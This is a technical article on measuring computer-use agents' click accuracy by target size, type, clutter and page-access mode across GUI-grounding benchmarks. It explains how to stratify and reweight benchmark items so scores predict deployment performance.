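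Enlarging the image tests the effect of size more directly, because it makes a target bigger without changing what the target is. Wu and colleagues took a model that clicks in a single step, cropped the screen around its first guess, enlarged the crop threefold and had the model try again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 62.3% on the professional screens of ScreenSpot-Pro. It fell from 90.4% to 84.7% on the everyday screens of ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are larger, perhaps because the crop removed needed context. How an agent's accuracy varies with target size therefore depends on whether it can zoom and when it does.

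A target's difficulty also depends on how much the software shrinks the screenshot before the agent sees it. Wu and colleagues used settings that allow up to 16,384 units per image, enough to keep a 3840 × 2160 screenshot at about full size. With those settings, the checkbox in Anthropic's example would keep nearly all of its 16 pixels.

Models also miss by choosing the wrong thing. MedSPOT consists of 216 short tasks in ten medical imaging programs. Shakeel and colleagues sorted each model's failures by where the click landed, but put failures on very small targets in a separate group. They counted any other failure as a near miss if the click landed just outside the target or within a set distance of the target's center, about 3% of the screen's diagonal (66 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen). Of GPT-5's 207 failures, 27 were on very small targets and only 3 were near misses. In 97, the model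 clicked in the strip of menus and toolbars at the top of the screen instead of on the target.

Both human formulas assume that clicks form a bell curve around the target, which would describe these errors poorly. Some errors may still be slips in writing the coordinates rather than wrong choices of target. A model writes a coordinate one piece at a time, so an error in the first of three digits moves the click by at least 100 pixels. GPT-5 is also an old model that completed only 2.8% of the tasks, and stronger models may fail differently. But the results suggest looking for features that require precision, such as small size, and features that make the right target hard to identify, such as a missing label or many similar controls nearby.

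### Size, icons and letters in PointerBench

PointerBench, from October 2026, lets readers compare these features on much stronger models. Sacco and colleagues tested 37 general-purpose models and 39 configurations of specialist grounding models on its three suites of 500 items each. Every screenshot measures 1024 × 768 pixels, so differences in screen size can't affect the results. A program generated the spreadsheets and text documents and recorded the exact position of each cell border and letter. The third suite has five items from each of 100 generated imitations of professional applications.

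| Model | Spreadsheets | Text documents | Professional applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 46.6% | 79.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 91.6% | 47.6% | 77.6% | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.8% | 49.0% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
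| Best specialist (MVP, 32 billion parameters) | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |

For the general-purpose models in the table, the suites with smaller targets were harder. The median target has the area of a square 41 pixels wide in the spreadsheets, 32 pixels in the professional applications and 15 pixels in the text documents. For the specialist, however, the spreadsheets were harder than the professional applications, although their targets are larger. Some spreadsheet items name a cell by its position relative to another. A leading specialist, UI-Venus-2-9B, got only 3.0% right when it had to count off such a distance, but it found at least 89% of the cells and headers that the instruction identified directly. The items that use relative positions are hard because of their instructions, so no measurement of the target would reveal their difficulty.

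Within the suites, models were 10.7 points more accurate on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest quarter, averaged over the combinations of model and suite. Sacco and colleagues note that the gap varies between suites and that size doesn't fully explain the errors. The average may also be a poor guide to any particular agent, because in many of the combinations the model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong, so the gap can't be large.

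The results also support measuring size by a target's shorter side instead of its area. The handle for changing a row's height is long but only a few pixels thick. Claude Fable 5 hit 78.1% of these handles, compared with 100% of ordinary cells.

In the professional applications, the type of target mattered more on average than its size. Icons were 38.0% of the items but 57.3% (215 of 375) of the four leading models' failures. Claude Fable 5 got 92.9% of text targets right, 85.9% of other controls such as sliders and tabs, and 71.1% of icons. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest gap between text and icons, at nearly 16 points. A model can find a text button by matching the words of the instruction to the words on the screen, but to find an icon it has to know what the picture means.

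Icons may be smaller than text buttons, which would explain part of their difficulty. Comparing icons with text targets of the same size would settle this, and the published item data make that possible. The instructions also specify the icon rather than any label beside it, so a click on the label counts as a miss. In a real program, clicking the label often has the same effect as clicking the icon, so the benchmark may exaggerate how often icons cause trouble in use.

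Clicks in text documents become less accurate as the targets get finer. The table leaves out 17 items on text in the document's controls and 134 items that required drawing a box around a passage instead of clicking.

| Target in text | Items | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 112 | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Punctuation mark | 23 | 78.3% | 39.1% | 56.5% |
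| Single character | 27 | 70.4% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| Caret position | 187 | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% |

A caret position is a place where the text cursor can be placed, such as the gap between two letters. All three models scored 21 to 26 points lower on caret positions than on words, a difference well beyond chance with this many items. The scores for characters and punctuation marks come from so few items that their margins of error are close to 20 points either way, so they can't show which of the two is harder. An evaluator could reasonably merge characters and punctuation marks into one stratum and keep caret positions separate.

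The 134 box items show how irrelevant items can distort a score. A correct box had to cover at least 90% of the passage, and at least 70% of the box had to lie on the passage. An agent doesn't need to draw a box to click, and the best specialist scored zero on these items because it returns only points. Without them, its score on text rises from 34.0% to 46.4%, and Claude Fable 5's rises from 69.6% to 74.6%. An evaluator who wants to predict how well an agent clicks should exclude these items.

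Language had little effect on difficulty. Half of the text items are in English and the rest are in five other European languages. Claude Fable 5 scored 69.6% on both halves, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the non-English half, but with 250 items in each half, that difference could plausibly be due to chance. For these languages d is close to zero, so the mix of them that an agent's users work in would not change the prediction much.

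Changing a model's settings can reverse which items are harder for it. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 58.8% on the spreadsheets and 68.8% on the professional applications. With medium reasoning, it scored 92.0% on the spreadsheets and 79.4% on the professional applications. Labelling the spreadsheets "easy" would therefore be right only for the medium setting. It is safer to name a stratum after a property of its items, such as "spreadsheet cell", and to measure accuracy in it separately for each agent and setting.

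### When the test itself is at fault

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% on PointerBench, although it can locate most of the targets. It was supposed to give positions in pixels, but it mostly gave them on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction. When Sacco and colleagues converted its answers to pixels, its score rose to 78.1%, which would have placed it third. The same conversion raised Qwen3.8 Max's score from 2.8% to 55.4%. Sacco and colleagues left the official scores unchanged because the test required answers that a program could act on directly.

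The error also shows how a fault in the test can be mistaken for a feature that makes targets hard. For a target at the center of the screen, 512 pixels across and 384 down, the model would return 500 and 500, and the program would click 116 pixels too low. The vertical error grows with the distance from the top of the screen, so a click meant for a button 20 pixels high lands inside it only if the button's center is within about 33 pixels of the top. An evaluator who sorted the results by position would conclude that the model can only click on targets at the top of the screen, and might weight the benchmark accordingly.

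It is therefore worth checking a sample of misses for a constant shift or scale before choosing strata. The software around the model determines whether the lower or the higher score better predicts performance in deployment. If that software also misreads the coordinates, the agent will fail about as often as in the test, but a developer would probably notice the error on the first day and fix it.

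### Crowded pages and what the agent can see

PointerBench measures single clicks on still images. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests short interactions with working web pages. It covers 97 types of interface component, from buttons and menus to date pickers and code editors, with 30 tasks for each type and 2,910 in total. A typical task takes a person two steps, such as opening a list and choosing an entry. One AI model wrote the task descriptions, another built the pages, and a person carried out every task twice to confirm that it worked. A program checks the final state of the page, so selecting the right filter without pressing "Apply" counts as a failure.

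The study tested agents on the same tasks with four kinds of access to the page. In the first mode, the agent received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a text version of what the accessibility interface reports. In the second, the screenshot had a number on each control. In both, the agent named the control to use. In the third, the pixel mode, it received only the screenshot and had to return coordinates. The fourth mode used Browser-Use, a separate framework that gives the model access to the page's code. Its results are not strictly comparable with the others because it allows up to 80 actions instead of 20.

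| Model | Accessibility tree | Numbered controls | Pixels only | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |

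GPT-5 mini succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks with the accessibility tree but only 48.9% from pixels. GPT-5.4 did slightly better from pixels. Weighting the items can't correct for this effect, because how an agent reads the page is not a feature of the items. An evaluator has to test the agent with the same access to the page that it will have in deployment.

Which features of the page matter also depends on the mode. Averaged over the models, medium clutter around the component lowered success by 14.3 points in the pixel mode and 0.2 points with the accessibility tree. Compact spacing lowered it by 13.6 points in the pixel mode and 4.5 points with the tree. GPT-5.4 did better from pixels on pages without clutter (86.1% vs. 81.6%), but better with the tree on pages with medium clutter (82.3% vs. 72.6%).

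These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because the instructions for generating tasks kept the easy ones simple and used clutter, tight spacing and duplicate controls to make others hard. Cluttered tasks may therefore be harder in other ways too. But the agents attempted the same tasks in both modes, and success with the accessibility tree barely fell on the cluttered ones. It should have fallen if those tasks had involved more complicated work, so the extra difficulty must be mostly visual, though some of it could come from compact spacing or small controls on the same pages.

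Only 12% of the benchmark's tasks have medium clutter. If half the pages an agent met in deployment had medium clutter, with the additional ones replacing uncluttered pages, an average pixel agent would succeed about 5 percentage points less often than on the benchmark. An agent that uses the accessibility tree would succeed about as often as on the benchmark. Stratifying items by clutter is therefore worthwhile for pixel agents but not for agents that use the accessibility tree.

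### Easy for people, hard for agents

The number of steps a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Guan and colleagues found nine types of interface component that people operate in two steps or fewer on average but that agents operated successfully less than 60% of the time. Agents resized table columns correctly in 24.4% of attempts, moved the divider between two panels in 38.3%, and set a slider with two handles in 39.9%. Guan and colleagues found no type that was hard for people and easy for agents.

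For drags, the relevant target size is that of the region where the drag must end, not that of the visible control. In one failed attempt, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a bar to 42%. The bar was only about 100 pixels long, so each percentage point took up about one pixel. The model found the right bar at once, but its drags were too coarse and it ran out of steps at about 28%. The bar was easy to hit, so a measure based on its size would have put this task among the easy ones.

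A person can watch the bar move and stop at the right value, but the agent sees the result only in the next screenshot, after the drag is finished. This difference probably explains much of the gap.

### Intended and realized difficulty

A test item may turn out easier or harder than its writer intended. For example, a designer may ask for a crowded form and get one with plenty of space between the fields. ComponentBench records both the intended and the realized difficulty. The model that wrote each task rated its intended difficulty in advance on seven scales, such as the precision required and the number of similar choices. The researchers measured the realized difficulty after the page was built.

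Replaying the recorded actions of the person who had carried out each task, and examining the page before and after each action, produced 24 features per task. A single snapshot would not have been enough, because menu entries have no size or position until someone opens the menu. Sixteen features come from the page itself, including the size of the smallest target, the space around targets, the density of controls, contrast and the number of similar components. The other eight come from general information about the type of component, not from measurements of the finished item. One of these is the tolerance, which determines how exact a drag has to be and would have been especially useful to measure for each task.

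The intended ratings predicted failure to some extent. The rating for precision had a correlation of 0.44 with the failure rate, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation between tasks. The correlation was 0.31 for the rating of how hard the target is to reach, and only 0.09 for the rating of how hard it is to tell similar components apart. Between the easiest and hardest of four levels, success fell from 83.0% to 49.5% in the pixel mode and from 87.7% to 71.4% with the accessibility tree.

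These correlations use ratings assigned in advance, so they don't show whether measured features predict failure any better. A stronger reason to prefer measured features is that an evaluator can compare their distributions in the benchmark and in deployment. For example, an evaluator can read a button's height in pixels the same way from a benchmark page and a field log. Nobody has assigned an intended difficulty to the buttons people click at work, so an evaluator can't calculate how common "level 3" tasks are in an office.

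Guan and colleagues also rescaled the 24 features and averaged them with equal weights into seven realized scores. These scores are convenient for describing a benchmark but hard to use for matching it to deployment, because two tasks with the same score can be difficult for different reasons. One may have a tiny target with plenty of space around it and the other a large target in a crowded area, and an agent may handle these very differently.

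### ComponentBench's hard-only set

The researchers designed a harder benchmark, ComponentBench-Core, from the measurements and from reports on where agents had failed. It has 912 new tasks on 45 types of component and leaves out the families that agents had already mastered. People needed an average of 5.2 steps per task, compared with 2.7 in the full benchmark.

Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85.4% on the full benchmark to 60.9% on Core in the pixel mode, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 77.1% to 37.7%, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 23. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on Core, scored 65.4%. Core separates models well, as the researchers intended, but its scores don't estimate how often agents would succeed on ordinary web pages. The full benchmark's scores don't either, since it has as many tasks on resizing columns as on pressing buttons.

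### Where to draw the lines between sizes

An evaluator who uses target size as a feature also has to choose the limits of the size bands. Shakeel and colleagues call a target small if it covers less than 0.04% of the screen and large if it covers at least 0.3%. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, these limits correspond to squares 29 and 79 pixels wide. They also tried stricter and looser limits, and small targets were the hardest every time. This supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size. Depending on the limits, the number of small targets ranged from 1 to 1,421. Accuracy on a single target isn't meaningful, and 1,421 is more than twice the benchmark's 597 annotated screenshots, so that count may include the same targets repeatedly.

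Wu and colleagues set their size limits at 0.09% and 0.25% of the screen, or squares 43 and 72 pixels wide at the same resolution. A button 35 pixels square is therefore small in their study and medium in the other. A toolbar button 20 pixels square, about the typical size in the field data, is small in both. Neither set of limits separates an ordinary toolbar button from a tiny one, though that distinction may matter most for predicting use.

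The researchers compared their system, which searches the screen in several internal steps, with a model trained on the same data that writes its coordinates directly. When they pooled the items from five benchmarks, their system's gains over that model were larger on small targets. But most of the small targets came from two of the benchmarks, so the larger gains could have been due to the software in those benchmarks rather than target size. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within each benchmark, which makes their analysis more useful.

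The pattern held in four of the five benchmarks, where the new system led by 5.6 to 18.9 points on small targets and the two systems differed by at most 1.3 points on large ones. The exception was ScreenSpot-Pro, where the largest gain was on large targets, but it has only 36 of those. Against a second, more similar model, the new system's average gain was largest on small targets in all five benchmarks, though several of the differences were within the variation between training runs. The comparison reports gains, not each system's accuracy by size, but it shows that target size can change how far one system leads another.

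### Choosing the strata

For an agent that clicks on coordinates, these results suggest stratifying targets first by the length of their shorter side, their type and how crowded the area around them is. The types should at least separate text, icons, caret positions and drags. An agent that works through the accessibility tree needs different strata, such as the type of component and whether the tree describes it properly. In both cases the evaluator should drop any feature that can't be measured in field data, because the weights depend on how often each feature occurs in use.

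It is often better to use fewer strata and measure each one well. Three size bands, two types and two levels of crowding already make 12 strata. If an evaluator divided 500 items evenly among them, each would have about 42, and an accuracy of 80% in one stratum would have a margin of error of 12 points either way. With 250 items in a stratum, the margin would be 5 points.

The evaluator should then measure the features on the finished item, in the image that the model receives and after any menu has opened. Size bands should have limits within the range of real target sizes, for instance at 10, 20 and 40 pixels, and the evaluator should merge neighboring bands that contain too few items. The same rules have to apply to the field log, because if annotators draw boxes around the visible icon in the benchmark while the log records the whole clickable area, the same button will fall into different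 strata.

The next step is to check that accuracy differs between the strata, and that each feature affects accuracy when the others are held constant. Comparing icons with text buttons of equal size, for example, shows whether the type of target matters in addition to its size. Large differences in accuracy within a stratum suggest that the stratum should be split. Spreadsheet cells that an instruction names directly may have the same size and surroundings as cells that a model has to find by counting, but the specialist's 3.0% shows that the two kinds belong in separate strata.

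If the hard stratum were defined as the items that the agent got wrong, accuracy would be 0% in the hard stratum and 100% in the easy one, and the weighted score would equal the share of easy tasks in use. Measuring that share would require running the agent on the tasks it meets in use and checking the results, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

Such a stratum would also include some items that the agent failed only by chance. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 equally difficult items. It fails about 20 of them, and on a second attempt it would pass about 16 of those 20. Guan and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they repeated runs on 278 tasks. Overall scores changed by at most 1.4 points, but the outcomes of borderline tasks varied from run to run. Evaluators can still use agents' results to help choose features, as long as the benchmark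 will not score those same agents.

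## How the targets in current benchmarks compare with real ones

An audit compares how often each kind of target appears in a benchmark with how often it appears in deployment. It shows which kinds count too much toward the average score and which are missing from the benchmark.

### Steps of an audit

The evaluator first converts the benchmark's target rectangles, like those in the field log, to their size in the image that the agent will receive. The evaluator then plots each set as a cumulative curve, which shows the share of targets smaller than any given size. A logarithmic size axis works best because targets range from a few pixels to many hundreds. If the benchmark's curve lies below the field curve at every size, its targets are too large throughout. If the curves cross, the benchmark may have too many targets at both extremes, or too few.

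The last step is a list of strata. The table shows one for an invented benchmark of 500 items.

| Stratum (shorter side) | Items | Share of benchmark | Share in use | Ratio | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 px | 10 | 2% | 4% | 0.5 | Under-represented |
| 10 to 20 px | 90 | 18% | 36% | 0.5 | Under-represented |
| 20 to 40 px | 200 | 40% | 45% | 0.9 | About right |
| Over 40 px | 200 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | Over-represented |
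| Caret positions | 0 | 0% | 5% | 0 | Empty |

Large targets count four times as much toward this benchmark's score as toward success in use. The smallest band has so few items that an accuracy of 60% there would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The benchmark provides no evidence about caret positions, which could add between 0 and 5 points to the agent's success in use.

Rare types of target can still have a large effect on whether an agent completes a whole task. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that a fairly small fraction of complex interactions caused a disproportionate share of advanced models' failures.

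The evaluator may know only a range for a stratum's share of real use. If small targets receive between 18% and 29% of real clicks, a benchmark in which they make up 55% of the items overrepresents them by a factor of 1.9 to 3.1. If the range is 4% to 82%, the evaluator can't tell whether the benchmark has too many small targets or too few.

### From ScreenSpot to ScreenSpot-Pro

The ScreenSpot family is a natural place to try this because most grounding papers report scores on it. According to *GUI-Actor* (2025), the original ScreenSpot was the first benchmark made specifically for GUI grounding. It has 1,272 instructions for phones, desktops and websites, and labels each target as text or an icon. ScreenSpot-v2 has the same number of items but corrects ambiguous instructions and errors in the rectangles that mark the targets.

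*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) sorted the items of ScreenSpot-v2 by the target's share of the image and compared the results of four models of the time. All four became less accurate as the targets shrank. The paper also criticized ScreenSpot for including screenshots cropped to part of the screen. Cropping a 1920 × 1080 screen to a 960 × 540 window quadruples a target's share of the image.

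For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues recruited people with at least five years' experience of a program and asked them to do their normal work in it where possible. The experts captured the screen with a shortcut key, drew a box around a target and wrote an instruction for it. The team preferred screens larger than 1920 × 1080, turned off display scaling, and captured both screens if an expert used two. The benchmark has 1,581 items from 23 applications and three operating systems. The targets cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot.

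When ScreenSpot-Pro appeared in January 2025, the best model scored 18.9% on it. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 92.7% for Astra without tools, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GroundingPI* (2026), a paper on a smaller grounding model, lists 93.17% for Astra.

Even small specialist models now score close to the maximum on ScreenSpot-v2. The model in *GroundAnything* (2026) scored 95.6% on v2 and 76.0% on Pro, while the largest version of *Seg2Click* scored 94.1% and 55.2%. The gap between them is 1.5 points on v2 and almost 21 on Pro. Seg2Click's accuracy in office work could be closer to either of its scores, depending partly on which benchmark's targets are more like the real ones.

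The mix of targets can still matter when the average is high. Astra scored 92.7%, failing on about 115 targets. If all of those were among the 259 smallest targets, which Seg2Click's evaluation separated out, Astra's accuracy on that group would be only 56%.

Scores on Pro also depend on whether the system can crop the screenshot and guess again. Li and colleagues raised the 18.9% score to 40.2% by cropping a 1024 × 1024 pixel square around the model's first guess and running the same model on it. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, the target then fills about eight times as much of the image. *MHVF* (2026) lists many later results of this kind, including 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with cropping in stages.

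Evaluators should also check which version of the file was used to compute a score. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of training methods for agents, counts 1,269 items in v2 and 1,555 in Pro, slightly fewer than the official totals.

### What 0.07% of a screen looks like

A target's share of the screen is its area divided by the area of the screenshot. A 1920 × 1080 screen has 2,073,600 pixels, so a 20 × 20 button covers 400 / 2,073,600, or 0.019%, and a 100 × 20 control covers 0.096%. Multiplying a share by the screen's area and taking the square root gives the side of a square target with that share.

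| Screen | 20 × 20 px button | 20 × 100 px control | Square covering 0.07% | Square covering 2.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 720 | 0.043% | 0.217% | 25 px | 136 px |
| 1920 × 1080 | 0.019% | 0.096% | 38 px | 204 px |
| 2560 × 1440 | 0.011% | 0.054% | 51 px | 272 px |
| 3840 × 2160 | 0.005% | 0.024% | 76 px | 408 px |

The squares only illustrate the area, since a target covering 0.07% of a 1920 × 1080 screen could also be 20 pixels high and 73 wide.

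### Are Pro's targets unusually small?

The targets in ScreenSpot-Pro cover a similar share of the screen to real controls. Their average, 0.07%, falls between the areas of a small square button and an ordinary menu entry on a 1920 × 1080 display. The median control in the *TargetFinder* screenshots is 9 pixels on its shorter side in an image 640 pixels wide. If the image is 360 pixels high and the control is twice as wide as it is high, the control also covers 0.07% of the image. The average target in ScreenSpot is much larger, with the area of a square about ten times as wide as a typical toolbar button.

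This comparison is the right one for software that shrinks every screenshot to the same size before the model receives it. A model that receives the full image has more pixels for each target. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, Pro's average target has the area of a square 76 pixels wide, which is larger than most buttons people click. Xie and colleagues' complaint about Pro's extreme resolutions is therefore weak for such a model if it concerns target size. It is stronger if it concerns the number of controls on the screen, since a large display with scaling turned off has room for many more, and the model has to find the right one among them.

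Unfamiliar software also makes Pro hard. *GroundingPI* reports that its model found 96.4% of the desktop icons in v2 but only 56.3% of the icons in Pro's computer-aided design programs. Those icons are probably smaller, but Li and colleagues point out that they also have specialized meanings, which rarely occur in the web data used for training.

*Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method that lets a model examine selected parts of the screen more closely. With the open model Qwen3-VL, the method raised accuracy on icons in office programs from 35.8% to 67.9%, and on icons in design programs from 14.1% to 40.6%. Much of the difficulty must therefore have come from small targets and crowded screens, though the model still missed most of the design icons. An agent that does ordinary office work will meet targets about as small as Pro's but fewer obscure icons, so its Pro score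 probably understates how well it clicks on buttons and menus.

### Were the earlier benchmarks too easy?

ScreenSpot's average of 2.01% is weaker evidence than it seems that its items are too easy, because the benchmark includes phones, which have small screens and need buttons large enough for a finger. On a phone screen of 360 × 800 density-independent pixels, a button of Google's recommended 48 × 48 covers 0.8% of the screen, about 40 times the share of a 20 × 20-pixel button on a 1920 × 1080 desktop. A benchmark with many phone items will have a high average even if every target is realistic.

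*UI-E2I-Synth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring only landscape screenshots. It divided the square root of each target's area by the square root of the screen's area and got 0.088 for ScreenSpot, which is equivalent to a square 127 pixels wide on a 1920 × 1080 screen. The paper concludes that the targets are larger than on typical desktop displays and that the benchmark may overestimate how well models perform. The cropped screenshots would explain at least part of the difference in size.

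Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, UI-I2E-Bench, has a ratio of 0.042, or a square 60 pixels wide. OS-Atlas, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 82.5% on ScreenSpot, 58.6% on UI-I2E-Bench and 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so its accuracy fell along with the average size of the targets. But size was not the only difference, since 63% of the instructions in UI-I2E-Bench describe the target indirectly, for example by its function. Liu and colleagues also chose their items by size and type, so the 0.042 ratio isn't an estimate of the size of what people click on.

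ScreenSpot's web targets are also unevenly spread across types, which average size doesn't show. When they sorted these targets into five types, the rarest made up only 3.2% of the items. In UI-I2E-Bench, where every type makes up at least 12.3%, their own model got 77.0% of text buttons right but only 44.4% of toggles, a group that includes checkboxes and switches. In a benchmark with few toggles, this weakness will have little effect on the overall score.

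The ScreenSpot items for desktops and websites therefore seem too easy for predicting how agents perform on full desktop screens. For phones, the published averages don't show whether the items are too easy, because nobody has compared those averages with a log of real taps.

### What an average size can't show

A few very large targets can dominate the average target area. If 95% of someone's clicks on a 1920 × 1080 screen go to buttons 20 pixels square and 5% go to a text area of 1000 × 600 pixels, which covers 29% of the screen, the average target covers 1.5% of the screen. That is not far from ScreenSpot's 2.01%, but the median target covers only 0.019% and almost every click needs precision.

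The averaging method also affects the result. Two targets that cover 1% and 9% of the screen have an average area of 5%. Liu and colleagues' method averages the square roots, 0.1 and 0.3, to get 0.2, which corresponds to an area of 4%. Their average of 0.088 for ScreenSpot corresponds to an area of only 0.77%, partly because they left out the phones and partly because averaging square roots reduces the influence of very large targets.

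A low average target area is more informative than a high one because it limits how many targets can be large. Since areas can't be negative, at most half of Pro's targets can cover more than 0.14% of the screen, which is twice the average. So at least half are no larger than a 54-pixel square on a 1920 × 1080 display. Wu and colleagues count only 36 Pro targets that cover at least 0.25% of the screen, which suggests that Pro has very few large ones. ScreenSpot's average is higher, but nine-tenths of its targets could still be tiny. Checking whether a benchmark has the right share of targets in each size band requires the full distribution.

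A benchmark could match the sizes of real targets but take them from the wrong programs. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025) counts every item equally, so a program's influence on the score depends on how many items it has. Vivado, a program for designing circuits, has 80 items, Excel has 64, and Word has 84. Office programs and basic operating-system tasks together make up 27% of the benchmark, and software for design, engineering, programming and science makes up the rest. The list includes no web browser or email program. This mix may suit an agent for an engineering firm, but for an agent that processes invoices, most of these categories are over-represented and web pages are missing.

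Although the experts followed their normal work routines, the items are not a sample of their clicks. The experts decided when to press the shortcut key and which target to label, and each screenshot supplied one item, no matter how often the expert used that target.

### How other benchmarks choose their mix

OSWorld-G is closer to deployment in one respect, because its screenshots show screens that agents reached, though in a test rather than in real use. Xie and colleagues took the screenshots, at 1280 × 720 and 1920 × 1080, from earlier agents' attempts at OSWorld, a benchmark of complete computer tasks. Of the 564 items, 337 require recognizing an element such as an icon, 268 require matching text, 252 require understanding the layout and 154 require fine manipulation. Many items belong to more than one group.

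Another 54 items have no correct target, for example because the instruction is to open Firefox on a screen where it doesn't appear. These make up almost 10% of the benchmark, and most of the models Xie and colleagues tested never refused. UI-TARS-72B, which got none of these items right, scored 57.1% overall but would have scored 63.1% without them. How often an agent receives an impossible instruction depends on the person or program instructing it, so an evaluator should treat these items as a separate stratum.

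*UI-Vision* (2025) covers 83 desktop applications with 8,227 queries, though *VenusBench-GD* (2025) notes that only 5,479 of them are about finding an element. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) reports that 1,772 of these are basic, 1,772 describe the element's function and 1,935 describe its position relative to other elements. Nothing suggests that people's requests divide so evenly among these three types.

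Even with fixed groups like these, researchers can weight the results differently without saying so. In Xie and colleagues' table of UI-Vision results, the averages for existing models are plain means of the three group scores, while those for the researchers' own models count every item equally. UI-TARS-72B leads one of their models by 25.5% to 24.8%. If every item counted equally for both, UI-TARS-72B's score would fall to 25.2%, and its lead would shrink from 0.7 to 0.4 percentage points.

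*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering six platforms, also has equal groups, with 1,194 easy, 1,194 medium and 1,194 hard questions. However, these are multiple-choice questions about screenshots and don't test clicking. The model that wrote the questions also assigned their difficulty, so the labels reflect intended difficulty rather than measured difficulty. The 3,574 grounding items are instead divided by type of description. Half describe the target's appearance and location, and half describe its function.

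Wang and colleagues state that 38% of the grounding items are for phones, and that phones have more items than desktops because mobile apps are more varied and their screens denser. Their table of item counts supports the first statement but contradicts the second, with 1,335 items for phones (37%), 1,621 for desktops (45%) and 618 for the web (17%). Variety is a reason to test more kinds of phone screen, but it doesn't show that 37% of an agent's clicks will be on phones, since an agent that works only on desktops will make none there.

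In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) at the automation company UiPath say that their benchmark's mix of actions reflects real automation. Selecting something accounts for 23% of the actions, navigation for 16.1% and typing for 11.1%. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, 50 that mostly involve copying and processing data, and 40 in imitations of business software such as SAP and Salesforce.

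These percentages, however, come from tasks the researchers classified after building them. They had designed the simple tasks, 60% of the total, to cover as many variations of each control as possible. As a result, 40 of the 226 tasks are about choosing dates or times, some on analog clock faces. A list of actions from the benchmark itself can't confirm that the business tasks resemble real work, though they may well do so. The proportions matter because the five agents tested in 2025 completed 67% to 85% of the simple tasks and only 9% to 19% of the complex ones.

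Practical constraints can make a benchmark's screens simpler, as in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. Running real apps and checking whether each task succeeded took 17,458 lines of code. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) argue in *MobiBench* that this effort pushes the makers of such benchmarks towards simple open-source apps. They compared screenshots from 105 AndroidWorld tasks with those from three other phone datasets and report that AndroidWorld's screens have 22.7% fewer elements than the average of the other three.

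The figure compares AndroidWorld's average of 28.2 elements with the average of 36.5 across all four datasets, including AndroidWorld itself. AndroidWorld's screens have about 28% fewer elements than those in the other three datasets. Im and colleagues also sorted the tasks by the average number of elements on their screens and tested an agent based on GPT-4.1, by now an old model, on AndroidWorld.

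| Elements per screen | Share of AndroidWorld tasks | Share of tasks in the other three | Agent's success on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 41% | 11% | 44.6% |
| 26 to 40 | 44% | 40% | 23.2% |
| More than 40 | 15% | 48% | 14.6% |

The agent completed 30.6% of the AndroidWorld tasks. If the tasks had matched the other three datasets' mix of screens and the success rate in each row had stayed the same, it would have completed about 21%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the last row has only 16 tasks and tasks with crowded screens may also be longer. Researchers put together the other three datasets too, so even the lower figure is not an estimate of success on the apps people use.

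## How to weight items so that the score matches deployment

Giving AndroidWorld the same mix of screens as three other phone datasets lowered an agent's estimated success from 30.6% to about 21%, without a single new test run. Statisticians call this calculation direct standardization. It multiplies the agent's accuracy in each stratum, a, by the stratum's share in use, q, instead of its share of the benchmark, p, and adds up the results:

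standardized score = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + qₖaₖ.

### The calculation on 500 items

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, grouped into three bands by target size. Agents A and B are a new pair here, with round accuracies to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Share of benchmark | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share in use | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Agent A's accuracy | 60% | 85% | 95% |
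| Agent B's accuracy | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| Item weight | 0.25 | 1.67 | 3.5 |

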